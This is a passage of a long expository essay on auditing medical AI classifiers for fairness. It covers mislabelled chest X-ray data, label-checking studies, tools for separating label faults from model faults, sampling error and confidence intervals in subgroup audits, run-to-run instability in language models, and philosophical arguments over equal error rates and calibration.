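If the doctors' misses were random, the classifier can't learn which patients they overlooked. It lowers every probability in the group by 30%, so a patient with a real risk of 25% gets 17.5% and falls below the threshold. The audit still finds the extra missed cases. If the doctors overlooked the faintest cases, the classifier learns to call faint cases healthy, and the audit finds no missed cases in the group that the classifier serves worst. Radiologists' misses are probably a mixture, since faint signs are easier to overlook but a hurried radiologist can miss anything.

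### The mislabelling argument

Besides their objection about prevalence, Bernhardt and colleagues used this problem against the 2021 chest X-ray researchers' suspicion that their classifiers had learned from doctors to miss disease in women, young people and Black patients. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the suspicion is right, some ill patients in these groups have the label "no finding", while patients with similar images in other groups have a disease label.
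2. The researchers split each collection at random into training and test images, so the test labels repeat the errors of the training labels.
3. A classifier that has learned those errors agrees with the test labels, and the audit may find no disparity.
4. A fair classifier detects disease in the mislabelled images, and the audit counts each detection as an error. So a fair classifier shows a disparity.
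5. A disparity is therefore evidence of algorithmic underdiagnosis only if the test labels are largely correct in every group.
6. But the training labels come from the same collection. If the test labels are largely correct, so are the training labels, and the classifiers had no bias to learn from them.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the classifiers learned their bias from the labels, but it explains the 2021 study's measurements less well. When doctors miss disease in a group, a fair classifier appears to raise more false alarms there. In the bell-curve example with random misses, its apparent false alarm rate is 21% in the affected group and 16% in the other. The 2021 study found fewer false alarms in the groups with more underdiagnosis, so a fair classifier tested against labels that omit the cases doctors missed would not produce the study's results.

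Step 3 also fully holds only if the classifier can identify the patients the doctors missed. When the misses were random (second row of the table), the classifier learned from biased labels, but the audit still found a gap. A classifier can also acquire a disparity without biased labels, for instance by using a patient's apparent age.

Bernhardt and colleagues argue that biased data make it hard to establish whether there is a disparity at all. This is their answer to an anticipated objection that the cause of a disparity doesn't matter clinically, because an ill patient misclassified as healthy suffers the same harm whatever the cause.

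I think the reply is about half right. If doctors' only error is missing disease, then the patients they recorded as ill really are ill, and a classifier that labels more of them healthy in one group is harming that group, whatever the reason. A hospital has grounds to act on that harm before anyone has explained it. But the reply doesn't address the ill patients whom the records miss, or what the hospital should do. Resampling or a new threshold can correct for differences in age or prevalence, but Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling is the most effective remedy for mislabelled data, and perhaps the only one.

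The reply also assumes that people with a disease label have a disease, which is often untrue in the public chest X-ray collections.

### How accurate the labels are

In these collections, a radiologist wrote a report on each image, and software later turned the report into labels. Errors can enter at either stage. *CheXpert*, the most widely used labelling program, applies hand-written rules and shares its name with the Stanford collection. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and the CheXpert collection, with 20 images per collection for each of six labels. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist accepted.

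| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All six | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The software seems to have caused most of the disputes. At least one radiologist rejected the label for 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 61 and 64 of these cases, respectively. (The published categories for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74, so the MIMIC-CXR figure is approximate.) In one report, the radiologist wrote that there was no consolidation to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

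The sample had equal numbers of common and rare labels, so these figures don't mean that half of all the labels are wrong. The lung cancer row also makes the labels look worse than they are. The collections have no lung cancer label, so Rafferty and colleagues used "lung lesion" instead, and many lesions aren't cancer. In about a fifth of the images, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it, so some of the disagreement reflects how hard the images are to read.

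False disease labels distort the missed-diagnosis rate at issue in 2021. If a healthy patient's only disease label is a false one for pneumonia, a classifier that correctly predicts "no finding" is counted as having missed a case.

Rafferty and colleagues didn't compare labels between groups of patients, so their audit is evidence of noise rather than bias. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels' accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

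That result makes it less likely that the software's errors explain the gaps by race and sex. But underdiagnosis rates are calculated on images labelled with a disease, and the radiologist checked only reports labelled "no finding", so errors in the disease labels remain possible. The check also could not catch disease that the first radiologist had missed, because the second radiologist read the text without seeing the image.

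Language models label reports more accurately than rules do. In *CLEAR* (2025), a labeller based on a language model beat the rule-based CheXpert program and CheXbert, a smaller neural network trained for the task, on every accuracy measure against expert labels. It was also better at rare findings such as fractures. But the gain isn't universal. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) notes that the reported accuracy of MAPLEZ, a labeller with a language model of about 70 billion parameters, was only comparable to CheXbert's, under a different scoring method.

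Reading reports better doesn't guarantee equal accuracy across patient groups either. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four labelling tools, including the CheXpert program and GPT-4. Their accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3% (AuntMinnie, *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*). All four made the most errors on patients over 80, at an average rate of 15.8% (EMJ, *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*). Older patients often have several diseases at once, which probably makes their reports harder to label.

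Labellers can also miss uncertainty in a report. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o extracted findings from reports on arm X-rays with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy but recognised only some of the cases where a human reader had marked the finding as uncertain. No labeller can recover a disease that the radiologist left out of the report.

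### Relabelling and later outcomes

Experts can look at the images again. Relabelling hundreds of thousands of them is impractical, but an audit needs reliable labels only for its test set. Rechecking only the images where the classifier's output differs from the records would save more work, but it would miss any errors the two share. In the opening example, it would clear the perfect classifier, because all 60 of its apparent false alarms would prove to be real disease. It would not expose the copying classifier, whose output always matches the records. To detect that classifier's errors, experts also need to recheck a random sample of patients for whom the two match. Among 100 patients from group A labelled healthy by both, they should find about seven who are ill.

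Two experts may disagree on a fifth of the images, and experts may miss the same things as the doctors they are checking. They also can't see a disease that leaves no trace on an X-ray.

Auditors can also check a classifier against what later happens to the patient, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* used three such outcomes: whether the patient survived the hospital stay, whether the whole stay lasted less than 10 days, and whether the patient left within a week of the X-ray. The classifier's probabilities of "no finding" were about equally calibrated across groups when compared with the original labels, but not when compared with survival, because patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" died more often than other patients with the same predicted probability. The results for length of stay also differed by age.

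Such a difference shows that the labels are biased only if equally healthy patients have the same outcomes in every group. Older patients may stay longer for reasons unrelated to their lungs, and good treatment can prevent the death that would have revealed a missed disease. The researchers say they can't tell whether the age differences came from the labels or from expected differences in care.

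An outcome used to avoid bias can also be biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known case in which algorithms predicted patients' future health care costs to find those who needed extra help. The predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system had historically underserved Black patients, so their costs understated their needs, and the algorithms directed too little help to them. An audit that compared only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed this bias.

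### Assumptions about how the data arose

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) start from a causal model of a medical dataset. The disease produces visible signs in the image, and it also leads to a recorded diagnosis, which a doctor or a labelling program assigns. A patient's group can affect this process at three points, and each effect may be legitimate or unfair.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Legitimate example | Unfair example |
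|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is commoner in old age | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics |
| Presentation | How the same disease looks | Breast density changes how breast cancer appears in men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later in the disease |
| Annotation | Which label the same signs receive | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software reads reports in one language less accurately |

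These mechanisms can produce identical data. The records for group A list 140 of 1,000 patients as ill, which fits a prevalence of 20% with 30% of cases missed and fits a prevalence of 14% with none missed equally well. An auditor who believes that doctors missed 30% of cases at random should divide every predicted probability for the group by 0.7, whereas one who believes that the disease is rarer in group A should leave the predictions unchanged. The images might distinguish the two explanations, since more of them would show disease if doctors had missed cases, but only if the auditor assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups.

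Jones and colleagues conclude that every fairness measure and every correction rests on causal assumptions, stated or not. They suggest identifying the mechanism behind a difference between groups, deciding whether it is legitimate, and only then choosing a measure or a correction. A rough test of legitimacy is whether the difference would remain if the classifier were used somewhere free of bias. The higher risk of Alzheimer's disease in old age would remain, but a difference caused by an old habit of overlooking disease in women would disappear.

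The framework makes assumptions visible, but confirming them requires knowing how the hospital referred, scanned and diagnosed its patients, which public datasets rarely document. For unfair annotation, Jones and colleagues offer only two options, either making strong assumptions about how the labels went wrong or relabelling the data under a consistent policy.

### Tools that try to separate label faults from model faults

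*KAISEN*, the auditing tool for clinical risk models, tries to detect the cause automatically with two measurements. For the first, it replaces the disadvantaged group's values in columns that stand in for group membership with those of a reference group, and records how much the predictions change. A large change suggests that the model relies too heavily on those columns. The second is the average distance between predicted probabilities and recorded diagnoses in the disadvantaged group, minus the same distance for everyone else. A large difference suggests faulty labels. The tool compares both results with those from a control dataset without injected disparity and selects the cause whose measurement increased more.

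The developers tested it on simulated patients with 16 diseases, generating each dataset three times. To simulate faulty labels, they flipped about 40% of the diagnoses of uninsured patients, compared with about 4% in the control data.

| Simulated problem | Runs | "Model" | "Labels" | "No material disparity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Model only | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels only | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
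| Both at once | 48 | 21 | 27 | 0 |
| Model only, with the wrong columns | 48 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

In the first three rows, all 144 of the tool's answers were correct. When both problems were present, it could identify only one, because its rule allows a single cause. The last row is more worrying because, when the developers gave the tool unrelated columns, it never identified the model as the cause and its output contained no warning. In 12 runs, its answer would have led the hospital to correct labels that were fine. The developers recommend using the tool's answer as a guide to further investigation and reporting the chosen columns alongside it.

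The design has two further limits. The control uses the same simulated patients without the disparity, and no hospital has such a version of its own records. The second measurement can find faulty labels only if the model disagrees with them. Random flips guarantee disagreement because no model can predict them, but the copying classifier at the start of this section agrees with every record, so it would score zero on that measurement.

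Gulamali and colleagues' method, AEquity, uses a small sample of the data, usually under 10%, and doesn't need predictions from a finished classifier. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct each group's data at increasing sample sizes. How quickly the reconstruction errors level off gives an estimate of how many patients the network needs to learn that group's data. If the estimates differ greatly between two groups with the same label, the label may be applied to different kinds of patient in each.

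The researchers tried AEquity on the health cost data with a sample of 1,024 patients. Among patients rated high-risk by total cost, the estimates of how many patients were needed differed between Black and white patients by 0.47, on a scale where 1 means twice as many. One group therefore needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. When risk was rated by the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer using AEquity would thus have chosen the fairer label before training a full model. In national survey data on mortality, the difference between the races was smaller for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00), so the researchers chose the five-year label.

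The label with the smallest difference can still be biased. Five-year mortality still differed considerably between the groups, and a count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more disease in Black patients, the count will understate their needs as well. A difference can also arise because the disease really varies more in one group. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't pinpoint causes and that someone has to obtain better labels once it detects distorted ones. They used AEquity on chest X-rays to decide which patients to collect more data from, but they didn't test the X-ray labels for bias because they had no gold-standard labels for comparison.

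## Sampling error and unstable outputs in audits

Even with a flawless reference diagnosis, an audit covers only a sample of patients, and its figures for a small group may depend on very few people. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* includes data on 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers each. Among the 35 women with cancer who were scanned on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than without it, a difference of two cancers.

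Sampling error is larger in smaller studies. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* had 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50, depending on how the researchers split the data, so detecting one more raises sensitivity for that group by 8 to 11 percentage points. The study's fairness correction narrowed the gap between age groups in three of five splits, widened it in one and left it unchanged in the other.

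### Intervals for one error rate

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms among the 12 healthy patients in a group. Its observed false positive rate is 0%, but a classifier with a true rate of 26% would also get all 12 right about once in 40 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 26%.

The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, 95% interval leaves out a true rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. With no errors among n patients, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). The autism algorithm wrongly labelled none of the 13 non-autistic girls, so the upper limit for its false-positive rate in girls is 25%, the same as the rate observed in boys.

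The Wilson interval uses a formula instead. For x errors among n patients, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The textbook (Wald) interval is simpler, at the observed rate r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), but it fails when errors are rare.

| Errors | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 24% | 0% to 26% |
| 1 of 12 | −7% to 24% | 1% to 35% | 0.2% to 38% |
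| 10 of 120 | 3% to 13% | 5% to 15% | 4% to 15% |

Exact 95% intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, but they are wider. Wilson intervals contain it in closer to 95% of samples on average, but the share can fall below 95% for particular rates.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 24 imaging tasks. The sample needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on the task, the performance measure and how the researchers averaged it. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 papers that one major 2023 conference published on outlining structures in medical images, and only one reported confidence intervals.

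### Gaps and ratios between groups

Auditors often use the bootstrap to estimate the sampling error in the gap between two groups. A program randomly draws a new sample from each group's patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the gap, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results. If some patients contributed several images, the program should draw patients with all their images, rather than individual images, because one patient's images tend to produce similar errors.

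The bootstrap understates uncertainty when a group has no errors. Suppose a classifier raises false alarms on 10 of 120 healthy patients in group A and on none of 12 in group B. Every resample of group B also has no false alarms, so the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in that group's rate. The bootstrap interval for the gap in false-alarm rates runs from about 4 to 13 points, which suggests a clear disparity. Newcombe's method, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals, gives −16 to +15 points.

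Ratios are even less stable. The ratio of 6 false positives to 1 false negative is 6. One more missed patient would halve it, and one fewer would leave it undefined. The one missed patient would be absent from about 37% of bootstrap resamples, and the ratio would be undefined in those.

### The largest gap among many groups

Audits often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Suppose a classifier misses exactly 20% of ill patients in every group, and an auditor divides 1,000 ill patients into equal groups. By a normal approximation, chance alone produces these gaps:

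| Groups | Ill patients in each | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 12 points |
| 20 | 50 | 21 points |

An auditor who compared the two sexes, and then compared 20 combinations of sex, age and race, would find a gap ten times as large in the second analysis, even though the classifier treats everyone alike.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that sampling error exaggerated all six summaries of group differences they tested, including the variance between groups. The variance is the easiest to correct. Its expected value is the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' rates, so subtracting the second term removes the exaggeration.

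An ordinary bootstrap adds sampling error back into the estimated variance in performance between groups, because resampling introduces a second round of error. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, even after the original sampling error was subtracted. Subtracting both rounds of error raised coverage to over 99%.

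The largest gaps also tend to come from the smallest groups. In *KAISEN*'s simulated data, groups defined by race and insurance together had the largest average gap, 70 points, but the smallest of them had an average of three patients with the disease. Small groups were also a problem in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which deals with equally good models that disagree about the same patient. Its data gave adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

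### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a classifier with no disparities, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. The strict correction used on the bowel disease table, which here means multiplying every p-value by 20, would miss many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × its rank / m, and flags it and all the smaller ones. On average, this keeps false findings to about 5% of those flagged.

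*KAISEN* combines this method with a permutation test. The program shuffles the group labels among patients with the same reference diagnosis 5,000 times and records the largest gap each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this gap is at least as large as the real one. The shuffled groups match the real groups in number and size, so chance inflates both sets of gaps equally.

Such a test can miss a real disparity. In the same simulations, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more.

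An auditor may also want a lower limit on the disparity in every group at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to compute these limits, with a rescaling step because the simplest version is too loose to be useful for small groups.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling moves each group's rate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest for groups with the least data:

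pooled rate = average + w × (group's rate − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and σ is the standard error of this group's rate. Suppose the average miss rate is 20% and τ is 5 percentage points. If the classifier misses 5 of 10 ill patients in a group, the pooled estimate is 24%. If it misses 200 of 400, the estimate is 46%.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested pooling on hospital records of people with diabetes. A sample of 5,000 divided into 32 groups by sex, age and race included only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 members. Three pooling methods gave much more accurate estimates than treating each group separately, especially for the small groups. One of them, structured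 regression, also borrows information from groups that share a characteristic, such as other Hispanic patients or other women. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

However, pooling can conceal real harm. If the classifier truly misses half the ill patients in the group of 10, a pooled estimate of 24% makes the problem look minor, so auditors should report the raw count beside the estimate.

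### How many patients an audit needs

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for planning an audit. With two equally large groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, their formula becomes

patients per group = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (gap² × s)

where r₁ and r₂ are the expected error rates and s is the share of patients who could suffer the error. For missed cases s is the prevalence, and for false alarms it is one minus the prevalence. If 10% of each group is ill:

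| Error rates to tell apart | Patients per group, missed cases | Patients per group, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 1,960 | 220 |
| 10% and 15% | 6,830 | 760 |
| 10% and 12% | 38,400 | 4,260 |

An audit can therefore have plenty of data on false alarms and almost none on missed disease. If the group with the 20% miss rate makes up only 5% of a random sample, the audit needs about 25,900 patients in total, compared with 3,900 when the groups are the same size. Recruiting extra patients from the smaller group costs much less than enlarging the whole sample.

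Some groups are too small for any difference to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the minimum group size for comparing the share of people who get an unfavourable decision. If 90% of the population gets one, a group in which everybody does needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. By the same arithmetic, if a classifier correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, a group with no false alarms needs about 35 healthy members for its false-alarm rate to be significantly lower.

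Showing that two groups have similar error rates requires an equivalence test. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend choosing a margin in advance and concluding that the rates are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. Their example margin is a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, but they say that choosing a real margin should be a clinical and ethical decision.

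They calculate that, with a sensitivity of 75%, an audit needs about 1,200 patients to show equivalent sensitivity but 11,100 to show equivalent miss rates, although each rate is 100% minus the other. Sensitivities of 75% and 90% have a ratio of 0.83, which is inside the equivalence margin, but the corresponding miss rates of 25% and 10% have a ratio of 2.5. A developer who reports only the sensitivity ratio could therefore pass a classifier that misses disease two and a half times as often in one group as in the other.

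One example is a model that predicts colorectal cancer recurrence, with data on 4,230 patients. The published rates imply only about 16 missed recurrences among non-White patients and 18 among White patients. Even if the miss rates were identical, the 90% interval for their ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.7, too wide to fit inside the margin.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Testing more patients reduces sampling error, but a language model may still change its answer between identical runs. The comparison of male and female case descriptions did not account for this variation.

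Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, built FairMedAgent, an auditing tool that measures how often a model's decisions change when the same case is rerun. It takes the model through triage, ordering tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation for a synthetic patient, then records six yes-or-no actions, such as admitting the patient or prescribing an opioid. The researchers ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything, which gives 45 pairs of runs for each action in each case. The instability floor is the share of pairs in which the two runs differ on that action.

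| Model | Instability floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4% to 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet (six runs) | 6.7% | 3.7% to 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8% to 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1% to 24.8% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4% to 28.4% |

(The researchers could not independently confirm the identity of the two Claude models.)

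For Haiku, the floor ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. The eightfold ratio between them is unreliable because the intensive-care figure depends on a single case. Its 16 disagreeing pairs can only have come from two of the ten runs differing from the other eight on that case. The case was absent from 1,784 of 5,000 bootstrap resamples, which left the ratio undefined in those resamples. The difference between the two floors is 15.7 points, with a usable interval of 5 to 27 points.

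A small pilot then compared patient descriptions on four cases, with one run for each description. There were 24 actions that could change.

| Change from the reference description | Actions that changed |
|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 5 of 24 |
| Black woman on Medicaid | 6 of 24 |
| White man with private insurance and limited English | 4 of 24 |
| Black man with private insurance | 3 of 24 |
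| White woman with private insurance | 1 of 24 |
| White man on Medicaid | 0 of 24 |

Four of the five apparent group differences were smaller than the difference between identical runs, and the fifth was larger by one action. Without the identical rerun, 6 changes out of 24 might have been mistaken for a finding about Black women. The researchers do not claim a disparity, partly because the reference prompt had been reworded at the prescribing step, which affects every comparison, including the identical rerun.

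A rate of changed answers below the floor, which is the rate at which answers change when the same description is run twice, doesn't show that the model treats groups equally. For each case, the expected rate of changed answers between two descriptions is the average of their floors plus the square of the shift in the action's probability. A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 1 point.

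McNemar's test is better suited to detecting a consistent shift, because it checks whether changes mostly go in one direction. In simulations of a 10-point shift, it detected the effect 44% of the time with 100 cases and 94% with 300. But when the shift favoured one group in half the cases and the other group in the rest, the test almost never detected it.

Auditors can make some models more stable by setting temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models run locally, but a model accessed through an online service still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut Haiku's floor by 39%. Either change alters the system under test, so the audit should use the same settings as the hospital.

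### What an audit report should state

A reader should be able to recalculate every rate and interval from the report. That requires:

- The count in every cell of the confusion matrix, separately for each group, with the number of patients as well as the number of images or runs.
- The threshold, the rule used to choose it and the data used to set it. If developers chose it on the test patients, the error rates will probably look better than they would on new ones.
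- An interval for every rate and every gap, with the method named. According to André and colleagues, the FDA already requires companies to submit confidence intervals with performance figures for AI devices.
- The groups, error rates and largest acceptable gap, all fixed before anyone sees the results, along with a minimum group size for testing. *KAISEN*'s developers had set no such minimum for combined groups, so they could not test the three combinations with the largest gaps.
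- For a language model, the version, settings and number of runs, and the instability floor for each output under every patient description compared. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend running the descriptions in random order and recording the times, since a hosted model can change during an audit without notice.

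## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

Even an audit with sound reference diagnoses and plenty of patients can find that a classifier misses far more disease in one group than in another. Statistics can't settle whether that is unfair. Grazioso and colleagues think that equal error rates and equally reliable results both matter in clinical use, and they call the choice between them an unavoidable normative one. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued about that choice for a decade, mostly using examples from courts and banks.

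### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to decide who gets a follow-up test for a lung disease. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The classifier uses only the scan to sort patients into four risk levels, and the risks are accurate in both groups. Group B's scans are harder to read, so more of its patients get intermediate risks.

| Risk of disease | Group A: patients | Group A: ill | Group B: patients | Group B: ill |
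|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 20 | 15 |
| 25% | 60 | 15 | 240 | 60 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 440 | 22 |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 300 | 3 |

The hospital considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it flags everyone whose risk exceeds 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 of 900 (8%) | 185 of 900 (21%) |
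| Total cost of errors (false alarm 1, miss 9) | 160 | 410 |

Two patients with the same risk always get the same decision, and no other rule based on these risks would have a lower expected loss. Both error rates are still about two and a half times as high in group B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, attribute such gaps to differences in the groups' risk distributions, meaning how patients' risks are spread within each group. Two groups with different prevalence must have different risk distributions, because a group's average risk equals its prevalence. The distributions can also differ when prevalence is the same, as in the hospital example.

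Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A decision-maker's standard shows only in decisions about people whose risk is close to the threshold, but error rates also depend on everyone far from it. Suppose the hospital scans another 1,000 people from group B, each with a 1% risk, and clears them all. Group B's false positive rate falls from 21% to 10%, even though nobody else's result has changed. Corbett-Davies and Goel, whose own example involves prosecutors bringing in more low-risk defendants, conclude that gaps in error rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. They advise estimating everyone's risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike.

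### The case for equal detection

The argument against the hospital's classifier starts from the patients who are ill:

1. Everyone who has the disease has an equal claim to have it detected.
2. Belonging to group B doesn't weaken that claim.
3. Ill patients in group B have a lower chance of detection than ill patients in group A.
4. So the classifier is unfair to ill patients in group B.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates in chest X-rays for a similar reason. They argue that if a classifier misses more disease in Black patients because the disease is rarer among them, it still puts those patients at a disadvantage, so the difference in prevalence doesn't justify the gap.

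Hardt and colleagues give a different reason, which concerns who should bear the losses from uncertain predictions. A lender may find it unprofitable to work out which members of a small group will repay their loans. The reliable borrowers in that group then lose out and can't do anything about it. If the law required equal error rates, the lender would bear the cost of its own poor predictions and have a reason to collect better data.

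Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate needn't come from poorer data. They built a model to predict violent reoffending in Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Its AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average risk. This lowered their false positive rate, which matched the rate for white defendants once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

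A developer could equalise false positive rates by discarding information, which is a good objection to equalising those rates alone. The objection is weaker against equalized odds, which also compares missed cases. If one group's score were barely better than guessing, it would almost certainly miss far more true cases than the other group's score at the same false positive rate.

The harder objection is to premise 3. In the hospital example, ill patients in both groups get a follow-up test if their scan indicates a 25% risk, but not if it indicates a 5% risk. Group B's 25% miss rate is an average over ill patients with very different scans, and critics say it isn't the chance any particular patient faced. Defenders can answer that people don't know in advance how clear their scan will be. Before the scan, someone who knows only that they belong to group B faces a 25% chance of being missed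 if they are ill.

Much of the dispute is about whether to judge fairness before or after the scan. A hospital buying equipment has to judge it beforehand, because it doesn't yet know which patients will have unclear images. A doctor looking at one scan can already see how clear the image is, so the group average isn't useful.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against equal error rates with an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin, labelled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads each label, uses it as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

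| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| "Heads" predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The predictor makes 12 mistakes about 40 people, but no alternative could be expected to do as well. Hedden's argument is short:

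1. The predictor is not unfair to anyone because of the room they are in.
2. It violates equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and eight other statistical criteria, all at once and with equal prevalence.
3. If a fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion.
4. So fairness requires none of these ten criteria.

Hedden considers eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements for fairness. He also argues in favor of calibration within groups, because if a score of 0.6 corresponded to different probabilities in rooms A and B, the same score would be different evidence in each room.

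In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a medical classifier estimates one patient's risk from other patients' records. They argue that these kinds of prediction differ morally, so a constraint that makes no sense for coins may still apply to people.

Hedden anticipates part of this. He accepts that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect which coin a person gets. But he needs only one fair predictor that violates a criterion to show that fairness doesn't always require it, and he seems to be right about that. His example doesn't rule out a narrower requirement, though, such as equal miss rates wherever group membership affects how well the classifier can detect a patient's disease. For instance, patients in group B might get less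 clear scans because their local clinics have old machines.

Hedden would probably say that the unfairness then lies in how the health system distributes scanners, and that the classifier's output only reflects the consequences. This distinction matters to an auditor because it determines whether to recommend a new classifier or new scanners, though patients in group B may not care much about it.

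### Whether calibration is enough

Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires even calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that we don't usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and questions why algorithms should be different. It therefore leaves open the option of correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that a lack of calibration between groups is discriminatory in some uses and harmless in others.

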